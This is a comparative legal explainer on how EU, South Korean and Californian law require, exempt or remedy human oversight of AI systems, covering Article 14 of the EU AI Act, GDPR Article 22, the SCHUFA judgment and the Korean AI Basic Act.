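# Human oversight of AI in law and standards: the EU compared with other jurisdictions

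## What human oversight means and how the EU divides it between providers and deployers

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people can understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system, or decide in its place. The legal idea is older than modern AI. France's data protection law of 1978 barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person, and in 1995 the European Community gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by a computer alone. Newer laws go further and require oversight of software that helps decide who gets a loan or which emergency call an ambulance answers first.

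The EU's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) divides the work of human oversight between two organisations, the provider and the deployer. The provider, which US state laws call the developer, develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, such as a bank, hospital or public agency, uses the system in its own work. The affected person is someone the deployer makes a decision about or the system may harm, and often has no dealings with the provider.

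Human oversight is commonly described as having a human in the loop or on the loop. A human in the loop must act before the system's output takes effect, as when a benefits officer signs each refusal before the letter goes out. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene, as when a control room operator monitors software that regulates pressure in a water network. The terms describe only when the human can act. An operator on the loop with a good alarm, an hour to react and the authority to shut the software down may have far more influence than an officer in the loop who signs four hundred refusals a day without opening a file.

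Both arrangements are subject to automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output, which researchers have measured in experiments with human reviewers. Opacity makes this bias worse. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one practitioner points out that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they cannot always tell how a model reached its result.

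Laws also differ in whether they treat human involvement as a duty, an exemption or a remedy. It is a duty when a hospital that runs a high-risk diagnostic system must assign a person who can override it. It can also exempt an organisation from other rules. If a bank's loan officer truly weighs each application, for example, those decisions fall outside the EU's limits on solely automated decisions. A remedy applies on request after the decision, so a customer whose loan a computer refused can have a member of staff review the case.

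The distinction between oversight as a duty, as a condition for an exemption and as a remedy matters most when nobody carries out the oversight. An organisation that neglects a duty breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. An organisation that fails to meet the condition for an exemption must follow the stricter rules. If oversight is a remedy and nobody requests it, the organisation faces no consequences, however poor its decisions.

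### What the provider must design

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest requirements short of prohibition. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party check before sale. A system can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of uses as exhaustive. Providers and deployers do not yet have to comply with the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an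 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start to December 2027 at the earliest.

The central rule is Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces from the consolidated law as at 27 July 2026. It requires providers to design systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Providers therefore cannot offer human oversight as a substitute for meeting those requirements.

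The provider may use either or both of two kinds of measure. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a display of the system's confidence beside each result or a control that reverses the result. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of every negative finding. The provider must identify both kinds before the system reaches the market, and the measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The deployer therefore receives an oversight plan from a company that may know little about its staff or their workload.

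Article 14(4) lists five abilities that overseers must have. A system that ranks emergency calls, one of the uses listed in Annex III, can illustrate them. The dispatcher must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, including any tendency to misjudge calls with heavy background noise, and watch for malfunctions (point a). The dispatcher must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially where the system recommends and a person decides (point b), and interpret the output correctly, such as whether "priority 2" expresses a probability of cardiac arrest or just a place in the queue (point c).

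The other two abilities give people control over the system. Point (d) is the ability to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Point (e) is the ability to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For emergency calls, a blank screen would not be a safe state, so the provider would have to make sure that the calls fall back into an order that dispatchers can work through by hand.

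An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, which a provider can influence only indirectly, through training material and screen layout. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" also applies to all five abilities. The provider's duty is to enable overseers to exercise these abilities. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch or oblige them to use their powers in any given case. The European technical standards that should supply more detail are mostly unfinished. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard by then, on quality management.

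Article 14 also does not generally require a human in the loop. A provider can satisfy it with a system that acts by itself under supervision, if that fits the risk. The exception is remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. (A passport gate that only confirms a traveller's claimed identity falls outside the definition.) Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act or decide on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

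The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are the fields in which public authorities have most reason to identify people at a distance. The exception allows legislators to require one reviewer instead of two, but police still cannot base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. Article 5(3) of the Act prohibits this for live identification in public places, and Article 26(10) prohibits it for identification from recordings.

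### What the deployer must add

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures under Article 14, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. Article 26(1) requires the deployer to use the system according to those instructions.

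Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Reviewers need authority to use the override in Article 14(4). A clerk who needs a manager's approval to depart from a score, for example, cannot override it alone. The Act does not define support, but it would most obviously include enough time to look at a case. The Act does not specify a number of cases per reviewer, and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures.

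Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system during use, on the basis of the instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products). It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, which may help a regulator establish whether anyone intervened. Deployers who use Annex III systems to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must also tell those people that the system is being used.

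The European Commission notes in the general part of its draft guidelines that a deployer may take on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A public agency that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for assessing benefit claims would have to design the oversight as well as staff it.

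Some deployers must also describe their oversight in writing before first use. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from deployers of systems for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it is likely to affect and what harm could follow. It must also describe how the deployer will implement the oversight measures in line with the instructions for use, and how the deployer will respond if harm occurs, including its arrangements for complaints. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27 does not cover critical infrastructure, or a private hospital or factory that provides no public service.

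Providers and deployers that neglect human oversight can be fined. Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provider's obligations or of the deployer's duties under Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower figure. Article 99(4) does not list Article 27, so penalties for skipping the impact assessment depend largely on the member states. The amending regulation made one exception by allowing the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisory body, to fine operators within its competence for breaches of any applicable provision. However, it has competence over deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider.

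### When a tool falls outside the high-risk class

All of these duties depend on classification, and Article 6(3) lets some tools out even though their use appears in Annex III. The general test is that the system poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four situations, any one of which is enough:

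- the provider intends the system for a narrow procedural task;
- the system improves the result of something a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the Annex III areas.

The Act's recitals give examples of systems that can be exempt from high-risk classification, such as software that sorts incoming documents into categories, improves the wording of a finished draft, checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from an established grading pattern, or indexes or translates files. A system that profiles people, by automatically processing personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems are exempt. Those that claim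 the exemption must document their assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database. The amending regulation shortened the registration form but kept both obligations.

According to the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. Article 6(3) might suggest that leaving the final decision to a person helps the provider, since a tool that only advises seems less influential than one that decides. But the law requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so adding it cannot exempt the system from that class.

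The draft does, however, allow the type and degree of human involvement to serve as evidence that a tool does only narrow, preparatory or improving work. The law firm Freshfields reads this as support for an argument that such a tool does not materially influence decisions. The scope for this argument is small because many systems that assess individuals profile them and so can never qualify for the exemptions. The exemptions should also be read narrowly because they depart from rules that protect fundamental rights, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its account of the draft.

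A provider cannot gain an exemption by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. The European Commission would assess components that jointly influence an individual decision as one system, even if some would qualify for exemption on their own. It extends this approach to AI agents that act through linked steps. A separable procedural function can still be exempt if it does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A provider also cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing promotes those uses.

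The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission was due to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July, before formal adoption. They cover only classification. Separate guidance on the requirements, including human oversight, is to follow.

### What an affected person can demand

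The duties described so far run between companies and regulators. Article 86 gives the affected person a right, but only to an explanation. If a deployer takes a decision based on an Annex III system's output, the person subject to it can obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right again excludes critical infrastructure, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

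A family that loses its housing benefit can learn that a risk score weighed heavily against it and use that knowledge in an appeal under national law. But the AI Act does not oblige the deployer to look at the case again or entitle the family to have a person reconsider the decision. The family would have to seek that remedy under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

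Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or similarly significantly affects them. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks this into three conditions: there is a decision about an individual, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has such an effect. Although the provision is worded as a right, the Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition in principle. It applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

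Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three cases: where the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, and where the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Human involvement can therefore exempt a decision from the article's prohibition, because a decision in which a person really takes part is not solely automated, or serve as a remedy after a permitted automated decision.

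An organisation could try to qualify for the exemption by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. In guidelines of February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that the human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 26(2) of the AI Act describes the overseer in similar terms. The guidelines leave open the harder case of a person who genuinely makes the decision but simply follows a number from another company.

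The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with that case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. As the law firm TLT recounts in *SCHUFA case*, a German bank had refused a woman a loan on the basis of a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her information about her data and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and the broad method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a probability and that its customers made the decisions.

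The Court held that the agency's automated calculation is itself an automated individual decision where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly, mainly to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could decline to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The referring German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

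For an organisation that relies on the exemption, the judgment makes actual behaviour matter more than the formal procedure. If loan officers nearly always follow the score, having one make the final decision does not take the score outside Article 22. The prohibition then applies to the scoring company, which needs one of the three exceptions. The contract exception is hard for the company to use because it usually has no contract with the person it scores. A German statute on scoring might have provided authorisation, but the CJEU left the German court to check whether the statute met the GDPR's conditions.

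As Verfassungsblog points out, the Court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave, so the ruling fits a practice of near-automatic refusal. It is unclear whether the ruling also applies if a bank's staff depart from the score in one case out of ten, or combine it with an interview and bank statements. The reasoning resembles the Commission's approach to Article 6(3). Under both, a company is responsible for its product's influence on the final decision, even if it calls the product mere preparation.

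Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow at the Université Grenoble Alpes, told the IAPP that organisations planning for oversight under the AI Act can take cues from the GDPR. However, the two laws set different tests. A lender could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act by having a supervisor who watches a scoring system and can halt it, even if no person took part in any of the refusals. Those refusals would still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR, whose rules the AI Act leaves unchanged. If the lender's staff instead decided every application themselves using a high-risk scoring system, Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply to the lender's own decisions, but the lender would still owe the full set of oversight duties under the AI Act.

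### The 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and the Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 6, 13, 14, 26 and 27, now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems (those listed in Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products.

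The European Union's amending regulation does not change the main oversight provisions in Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86. It changes Article 27 only to spare deployers duplicate work. They can refer to, or copy from, the data protection impact assessment they make under the GDPR, and the AI Office must offer a questionnaire with an automated tool. The regulation also weakens a separate duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers in general must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. The people whom a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system will still need the competence and training required by Article 26(2).

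Another amendment, the new Article 2(13), allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15, including the design duty in Article 14, for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection. The provision also covers Articles 17 to 25 but not Article 26, so deployers of these products must still assign competent overseers. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027.

The amendment treats machinery differently, moving it to the group of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law. The list of provisions these must reflect includes the design requirements of Articles 13 and 14 but not the deployer duties in Article 26. The provider's oversight duties will therefore carry over to AI in machinery, but nothing in the amendment carries over the deployer's. Any duty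 to assign people to oversee the AI would have to come from elsewhere, such as workplace safety law.

The transitional rule may matter more in practice than either change. Under Article 111(2), operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply come under the Act only if the systems' design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A private bank could therefore keep using a scoring system from 2026 for years without any duty under Article 26, as long as the design stays the same. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities themselves, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

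Article 86's right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains it. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. Article 111(2) also appears to exempt operators of all high-risk systems now on the market from the Act's requirements, except its prohibitions, until those systems are significantly redesigned. On that reading, the right currently applies to almost no systems, though no court has ruled on the point.

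Until the end of 2027, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main general EU rule under which someone can insist on a human decision-maker. It too may change, because the Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025 as part of a set of amendments to the GDPR. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the amendments when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* after the AI Act amendment took effect.

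## South Korea: a duty of human oversight that reaches few systems

South Korea has required human oversight of some AI systems since its AI Basic Act entered into force on 22 January 2026, well before the postponed EU rules. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Sangchul Park, 2026) reports that the Korean legislature modelled the Act on the EU AI Act, but with lighter duties and lower penalties. The responsible ministry has since interpreted the Korean Act so narrowly that, by its own account, few systems now in use fall under the strictest rules.

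Article 34 of the Act applies to every "AI business operator" that provides high-impact AI, or a product or service that uses it. The Act defines high-impact AI as a system that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and is used in a listed area such as energy, healthcare or loan review. The operator must manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, have people manage and oversee the system, and keep records of these measures.

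The Korean Act gives this whole list to a single category, while the EU assigns separate duties to providers and deployers. That category covers developers, who develop AI and provide it to others, and "AI-using business operators", who use a developer's AI to provide their own AI products or services. A company that builds a high-impact system on someone else's general-purpose model counts as a developer.

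### What the notice and guideline ask for

Article 34 gives no further detail on oversight. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), which administers the Act, provided it in a notice and in a guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators (*고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*). The final guideline of January 2026 keeps the two stages of the September 2025 drafts. *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, summarises those drafts.

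Under Article 7 of the notice, operators must decide during development when a person can intervene in the system. They must also provide a way to immediately halt the system or change its behaviour, such as an emergency stop. Once the system is operating, they must plan regular inspections for errors and declining performance, and provide training on what the system can do.

The guideline divides this work between the two kinds of operator. For software that runs a drinking water plant, the developer would design an alarm that calls for human review when, say, a chlorine reading leaves its normal range. A company that uses the software to provide a service to plants would need the authority and tools to pause it, and might keep logs to find out what went wrong. Both must plan inspections and ways for people to check and correct results. The developer teaches the service company how to operate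 the system, including how to handle common errors, and the service company tries to teach its users about the system's limits.

Operators choose how much oversight to provide. The ministry explains that intervention can be constant or exceptional depending on the risk, and that nobody has to watch a system around the clock. Existing staff can oversee it alongside other jobs, as long as the operator has clearly defined when they can step in and what authority they have. One of the guideline's examples is the NHS Business Services Authority in Britain, whose software extracts data from about 54 million paper prescriptions and other documents a month. Staff check only the documents for which the software's confidence falls below a threshold.

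Most of these measures are meant for malfunctions, but a scoring model could work exactly as its developer intended, misjudge a particular borrower and never set off an alarm. The notice does not mention automation bias. When the ministry compares its oversight duty with the EU's AI Act, it cites only two of the five abilities in Article 14(4), understanding the system and being able to stop it.

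The guideline is not binding, and Article 34(2) only allows the minister to recommend that operators follow the notice. By contrast, Article 27 of the presidential decree that implements the Act requires operators to publish the name and contact details of the person who oversees each high-impact system, and to keep evidence of their measures for five years. A using operator that does not significantly change a system's functions is treated as having dealt with risk management, explanation and user protection if the developer has already done so. The decree does not extend this relief to human oversight, so the using operator must arrange its own.

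### How human involvement removes the duty

Before supplying a system, an operator must assess whether it is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm the result. Under the ministry's separate guideline on classification, the operator first checks whether the system operates in a listed area, and then whether its effect on life, safety or rights could be significant. Andrew Eichen, writing for the IAPP, explains that the second answer often depends on human review. A system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority examines the output in substance and makes the final decision, but it is more likely to be high-impact if the review is largely a formality.

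Park lists the categories in the guideline of 22 January 2026, grouped here by the test that applies.

| Main test | Uses that count as high-impact |
|---|---|
| Full automation, or no active human control | Electricity and drinking water supply; healthcare services in which medical professionals cannot actively intervene; hiring; certain public services, for decisions on eligibility, rank or cost; self-driving cars at Level 4 or above; self-navigating ships and aircraft |
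| Significant influence of AI on the decision | Certain types of loan review |
| Type of product, facility or use | Medical devices in the highest risk class; certain nuclear facilities; certain uses of biometric data in criminal investigation or arrest; trains and certain other transport systems; level tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary education |

A loan review system can qualify without being fully automated, unlike systems for the other decisions about individuals. A bank cannot take its scoring system out of the class merely by having a loan officer sign the refusal, if the score still significantly affects the outcome. The boundaries may have moved since January. The ministry adopted a revised guideline a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*. In September the government was revising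 the criteria again to make them more specific, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026).

According to Park, the ministry said in January that the rules are aimed at future risks and that few uses currently qualify apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive within set conditions without a human ready to take over. This is hard to reconcile with the loan category unless "certain types" is very narrow, since lenders already rely on automated scores. Even the makers of self-driving cars may have few duties under Article 34, because the decree exempts self-driving cars, digital medical products, nuclear facilities and self-navigating ships from some or all of its duties if they comply with their own sector's laws.

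Human involvement therefore exempts a system in South Korea, as it does in California. The European Commission takes nearly the opposite position in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

South Korea's duty of human oversight applies mainly where nobody takes part in individual decisions. If officials use a software-generated score to help them decide each benefit claim, for example, the software's supplier will generally not have to provide inspections or training, but it may have to provide both if the agency replaces the officials with full automation. The duty therefore does little for officials who need enough time and knowledge to disagree with the score.

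A nominal reviewer should not be enough for the exemption. Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, warns in the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) that a human name in the approval box will hardly help a company whose staff copy the AI's result. A screen with only an "approve" button may even be evidence that the review was a formality. Lee advises companies to record why they concluded that a system was not high-impact. But suppliers have to reach that conclusion before they provide the system, when they can only predict how their customers' staff will use it.

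### Who owes the duty and whom it protects

Park's main criticism is that the ministry moved duties from deployers to developers and distributors. Suppose one company develops a loan-scoring system, another resells it and a bank uses it to assess a customer. Under the EU's AI Act, the bank is a deployer and has duties. On Park's reading of the Korean guidelines, the developer and the reseller are AI business operators, but the bank is a "user" because it does not supply AI to anyone else. The developer and the reseller are then responsible for the bank's share of the oversight, although they take no part in its lending decisions.

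The same reading changes whom the law protects. The Act requires operators to inform and protect users, defined as those who receive an AI product or service, so the developer would have to protect the bank. The customer is an "affected person", whom the Act protects only through an impact assessment that operators must "endeavor" to carry out. The duty guideline recommends other ways to take affected persons into account, but Park argues some of these recommendations have no basis in the Act and add to the confusion. The published contact for oversight would be someone at the developer or reseller, who cannot reverse the bank's refusal.

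Park argues that developers usually have no practical way to intervene once a customer is running their system. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may not even know whom to train. Park thinks the term "AI-using business operator" fits deployers better than resellers. A court could adopt that interpretation, because the guidelines do not bind judges.

The ministry's exemption of deployers is less certain than Park suggests. In the duty guideline, the ministry tells using operators that they need a risk management plan even if they only operate a system they bought. Eichen also counts businesses that use off-the-shelf AI to provide services as using operators. Lee Kwang-wook, another lawyer at Hwawoo, is more cautious, writing in the column *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) that internal use alone does not make a company an operator.

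Companies were still unsure in the autumn. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, complained that AI used only internally faced the same rules as services for customers, according to the Busan Ilbo report *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). In November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the law for not making clear who owes which duties, as Kim Dong-won reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026).

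The ministry says it wanted to avoid unnecessary burdens and describes the Act as following a principle of "minimum necessary regulation". Bae, Kim & Lee report that it held more than 70 consultations on the implementing rules. Extending the duties to every deployer would have brought banks, hospitals and manufacturers under a new regulator in addition to their existing ones. Park accepts that overlap was a real problem but also sees an institutional cause, since the ministry's AI policy division descends from a telecommunications regulator that was used to protecting customers from network operators. Park is not a neutral observer, having taken part in the presidential AI council and chaired a subcommittee whose draft became the prototype for the council's plan to amend the Act.

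The ministry's approach satisfied neither industry nor civil society. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) had asked it to separate the duties of developers from those of deployers and to limit "user" to the end user. Four civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, had wanted an EU-style law with prohibitions. Park reports that the day after the Act took effect, they accused the ministry of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. In December 2025 the National Human Rights Commission recommended changes to the draft decree to protect human dignity and other rights. Park wants less general regulation of AI than the four groups do, but agrees with them that the law neglects the people AI may harm.

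### Could deployers and developers share the task?

Park proposes dividing oversight by type of risk. If a system affects people's rights, the deployer, which makes the final decision, should keep a human in the loop. If it affects safety, the developer should keep a human on the loop who can act in an emergency.

The first half of the proposal places the duty on the organisation that can carry it out. Only the bank can give its loan officers time to read a file or authority to depart from a score. South Korea would also have to change its classification rules. Under the current rules, a deployer that provided substantive human review would often take its system out of the high-impact class, and so would no longer have a duty to provide that review.

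The second half is weaker. It suits a fleet of self-driving cars that the developer monitors from a control centre. It suits a water plant less well, because the people who can see the pumps and switch to manual control work for the plant, and a remote shutdown by the developer could cause the emergency it was meant to prevent. Park's own objection to the ministry's guideline, that developers usually cannot intervene in their customers' operations, applies here too. Some systems also affect both rights and safety. Software that allocates intensive care beds, for example, determines who gets treatment, and a patient could die waiting for a slow review.

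Later in the same article, Park recommends removing real-time oversight and other deployment-stage duties from the Act and leaving them to sector-specific laws. Of these duties, the Act would keep only the duty to build functions that make oversight possible in safety-critical uses. This would solve the problem of the distant developer, since the developer would supply the stop button and the plant's staff would press it. But the Act would no longer require a human in the loop, so a loan applicant's protection would depend on financial or data protection law.

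### Enforcement and the right to refuse automated decisions

The ministry can investigate operators and order them to correct or suspend a practice. Fines are limited to 30 million won (about $20,000), a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum. Bae, Kim & Lee list three grounds for a fine: failing to give users advance notice of AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order. An operator that provides no human oversight would therefore be fined only if it ignored an order to provide it.

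Even that is unlikely for now. The ministry has announced a grace period for investigations and fines of at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest, with exceptions for serious cases such as deaths or human rights abuses. The duties already apply, though, and the ministry can still issue corrective orders, as Eichen points out.

Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act gives people a separate right. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (Yang, 2025) identifies this article as the main protection for people whose data AI systems process. Since March 2024, people have been able to refuse a decision that a fully automated system makes using their personal data, if it significantly affects their rights or duties. They can also ask for an explanation. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or take another step, such as having a person process the case again or explaining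 the result, unless it has a legitimate reason not to.

Unlike the prohibition in Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, the Korean right to refuse an automated decision takes effect only when someone objects. The right to refuse does not apply if the decision rests on the person's consent, a legal requirement or the needs of a contract. The Korean article also excludes automated decisions that administrative agencies take under general administrative law.

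The right covers only fully automated decisions, so a customer cannot use it if a loan officer looked at the file briefly and followed the score. The AI Basic Act may still apply to the scoring system, because loan review can count as high-impact without being fully automated. But the Act's duties would protect the bank, as the user, and would not entitle the customer to a new decision.

### Amendments since January

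The National Assembly passed its first amendment to the AI Basic Act in December 2025, before the Act took effect. The part that came into force on 21 July 2026 concerns public bodies' adoption of AI products and support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). It does not address how oversight duties are divided.

In February 2026 the presidential AI council instructed the ministry to prepare a broader revision of the Act, which would protect affected persons instead of users and clarify the duties of developers, distributors and deployers. The ministry has set up a task force, but Park questions how much of the plan will reach the final bill.

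Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills between 22 June and 3 August, all still pending on 7 August, as Ahn Se-jun reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026). One would require operators to set limits in advance on what AI agents are authorised to do. Another would add a category of high-impact AI for systems that significantly influence how employers assign tasks to workers and manage them. Unless the ministry also changed its classification guideline, a manager's substantive review could still keep many of those systems from being classified as high-impact.

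## California and Colorado: human involvement as an exemption and human review as a remedy

California and Colorado will both regulate automated decision-making technology (ADMT) from 1 January 2027, but they use human involvement for different purposes. In California, as in South Korea, a business can exempt a tool from the rules by having a competent person make the decision. In Colorado, someone who is turned down can ask for a person to reconsider if the technology contributed to the decision. A separate California law requires that a human make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment.

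### California's three-part test

The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the state's rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), its general privacy law. Section 7001(e) of the regulations defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or "substantially replace", human decision-making. Under the final wording, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement".

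Human involvement requires a reviewer who meets three conditions. Suppose a property company's software gives each rental applicant a score out of 100. The letting agent must know how to interpret and use the score, including what a 41 predicts. The agent must also review and analyse the score together with any other relevant information, such as references and rent records. Finally, the agent must be empowered to act on this review, either by deciding the application or by changing the result. An agent who needs head office's permission to accept anyone below 50 would probably not meet this last condition.

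If the agent meets all three conditions, the regulations' ADMT duties do not apply to the company. If not, the company must give applicants notice before using the tool, a way to opt out or appeal, and, on request, information about how the tool produced its output. These duties cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. They apply only to businesses that meet one of the CCPA's thresholds: annual revenue of about $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

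California therefore does not oblige anyone to oversee a system. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it generally allows solely automated decisions, with notice and a choice. The Californian test also concerns what the reviewer knows and does, whereas the SCHUFA judgment depended on how strongly lenders relied on the score. A Californian lender whose staff agreed with every score could in principle still pass if they had really analysed each file, though it might struggle to convince a regulator.

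### How the definition narrowed

The California Privacy Protection Agency announced its first proposal in November 2023 in *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023). Under that draft, having a human reviewer would have made little difference to whether a system was covered. The definition, as the IAPP quoted it, included systems that "make or execute a decision or facilitate human decision making", so a system that produced a score could have been covered even if a loan officer treated the score as one consideration among many.

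The California Privacy Protection Agency's March 2024 version, *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), covered only tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions, meaning that a person uses the output as a "key factor". Its example was a reviewer who relies on a score as a primary factor. The agency's formal proposal that November, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), kept the phrase "substantially facilitate".

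Business groups objected, and the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued that the agency was turning a privacy law into general AI regulation and that the statute allowed an opt-out only from significant decisions made without human involvement. The agency rejected the legal argument, pointing out that the CCPA does not limit its powers to "solely" automated decisions, but it made the change anyway, so the final text says "substantially replace".

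The California Privacy Protection Agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use of the technology, simplify compliance "at this time" and align more closely with other jurisdictions. It may widen the definition again later. The same revision removed language about evaluating the need for human involvement from the rules on risk assessments.

Critics feared that companies would now appoint nominal reviewers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises their comments and the agency's replies. Some warned that a person's "glancing involvement" would free a company from the rules, and that companies had already used this strategy to avoid New York City's law on automated employment tools. Others cited automation bias and reviewers who lack the expertise to question a system. One proposal would have required reviewers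 to have enough time and resources as well as authority.

The agency declined to add those words. It replied that a reviewer has to analyse the output, "which includes devoting the necessary time and resources". A regulator could use that reply against a business that allows reviewers ten seconds per file. But the reply is in the agency's answers to comments, not in the regulation, and it sets no minimum.

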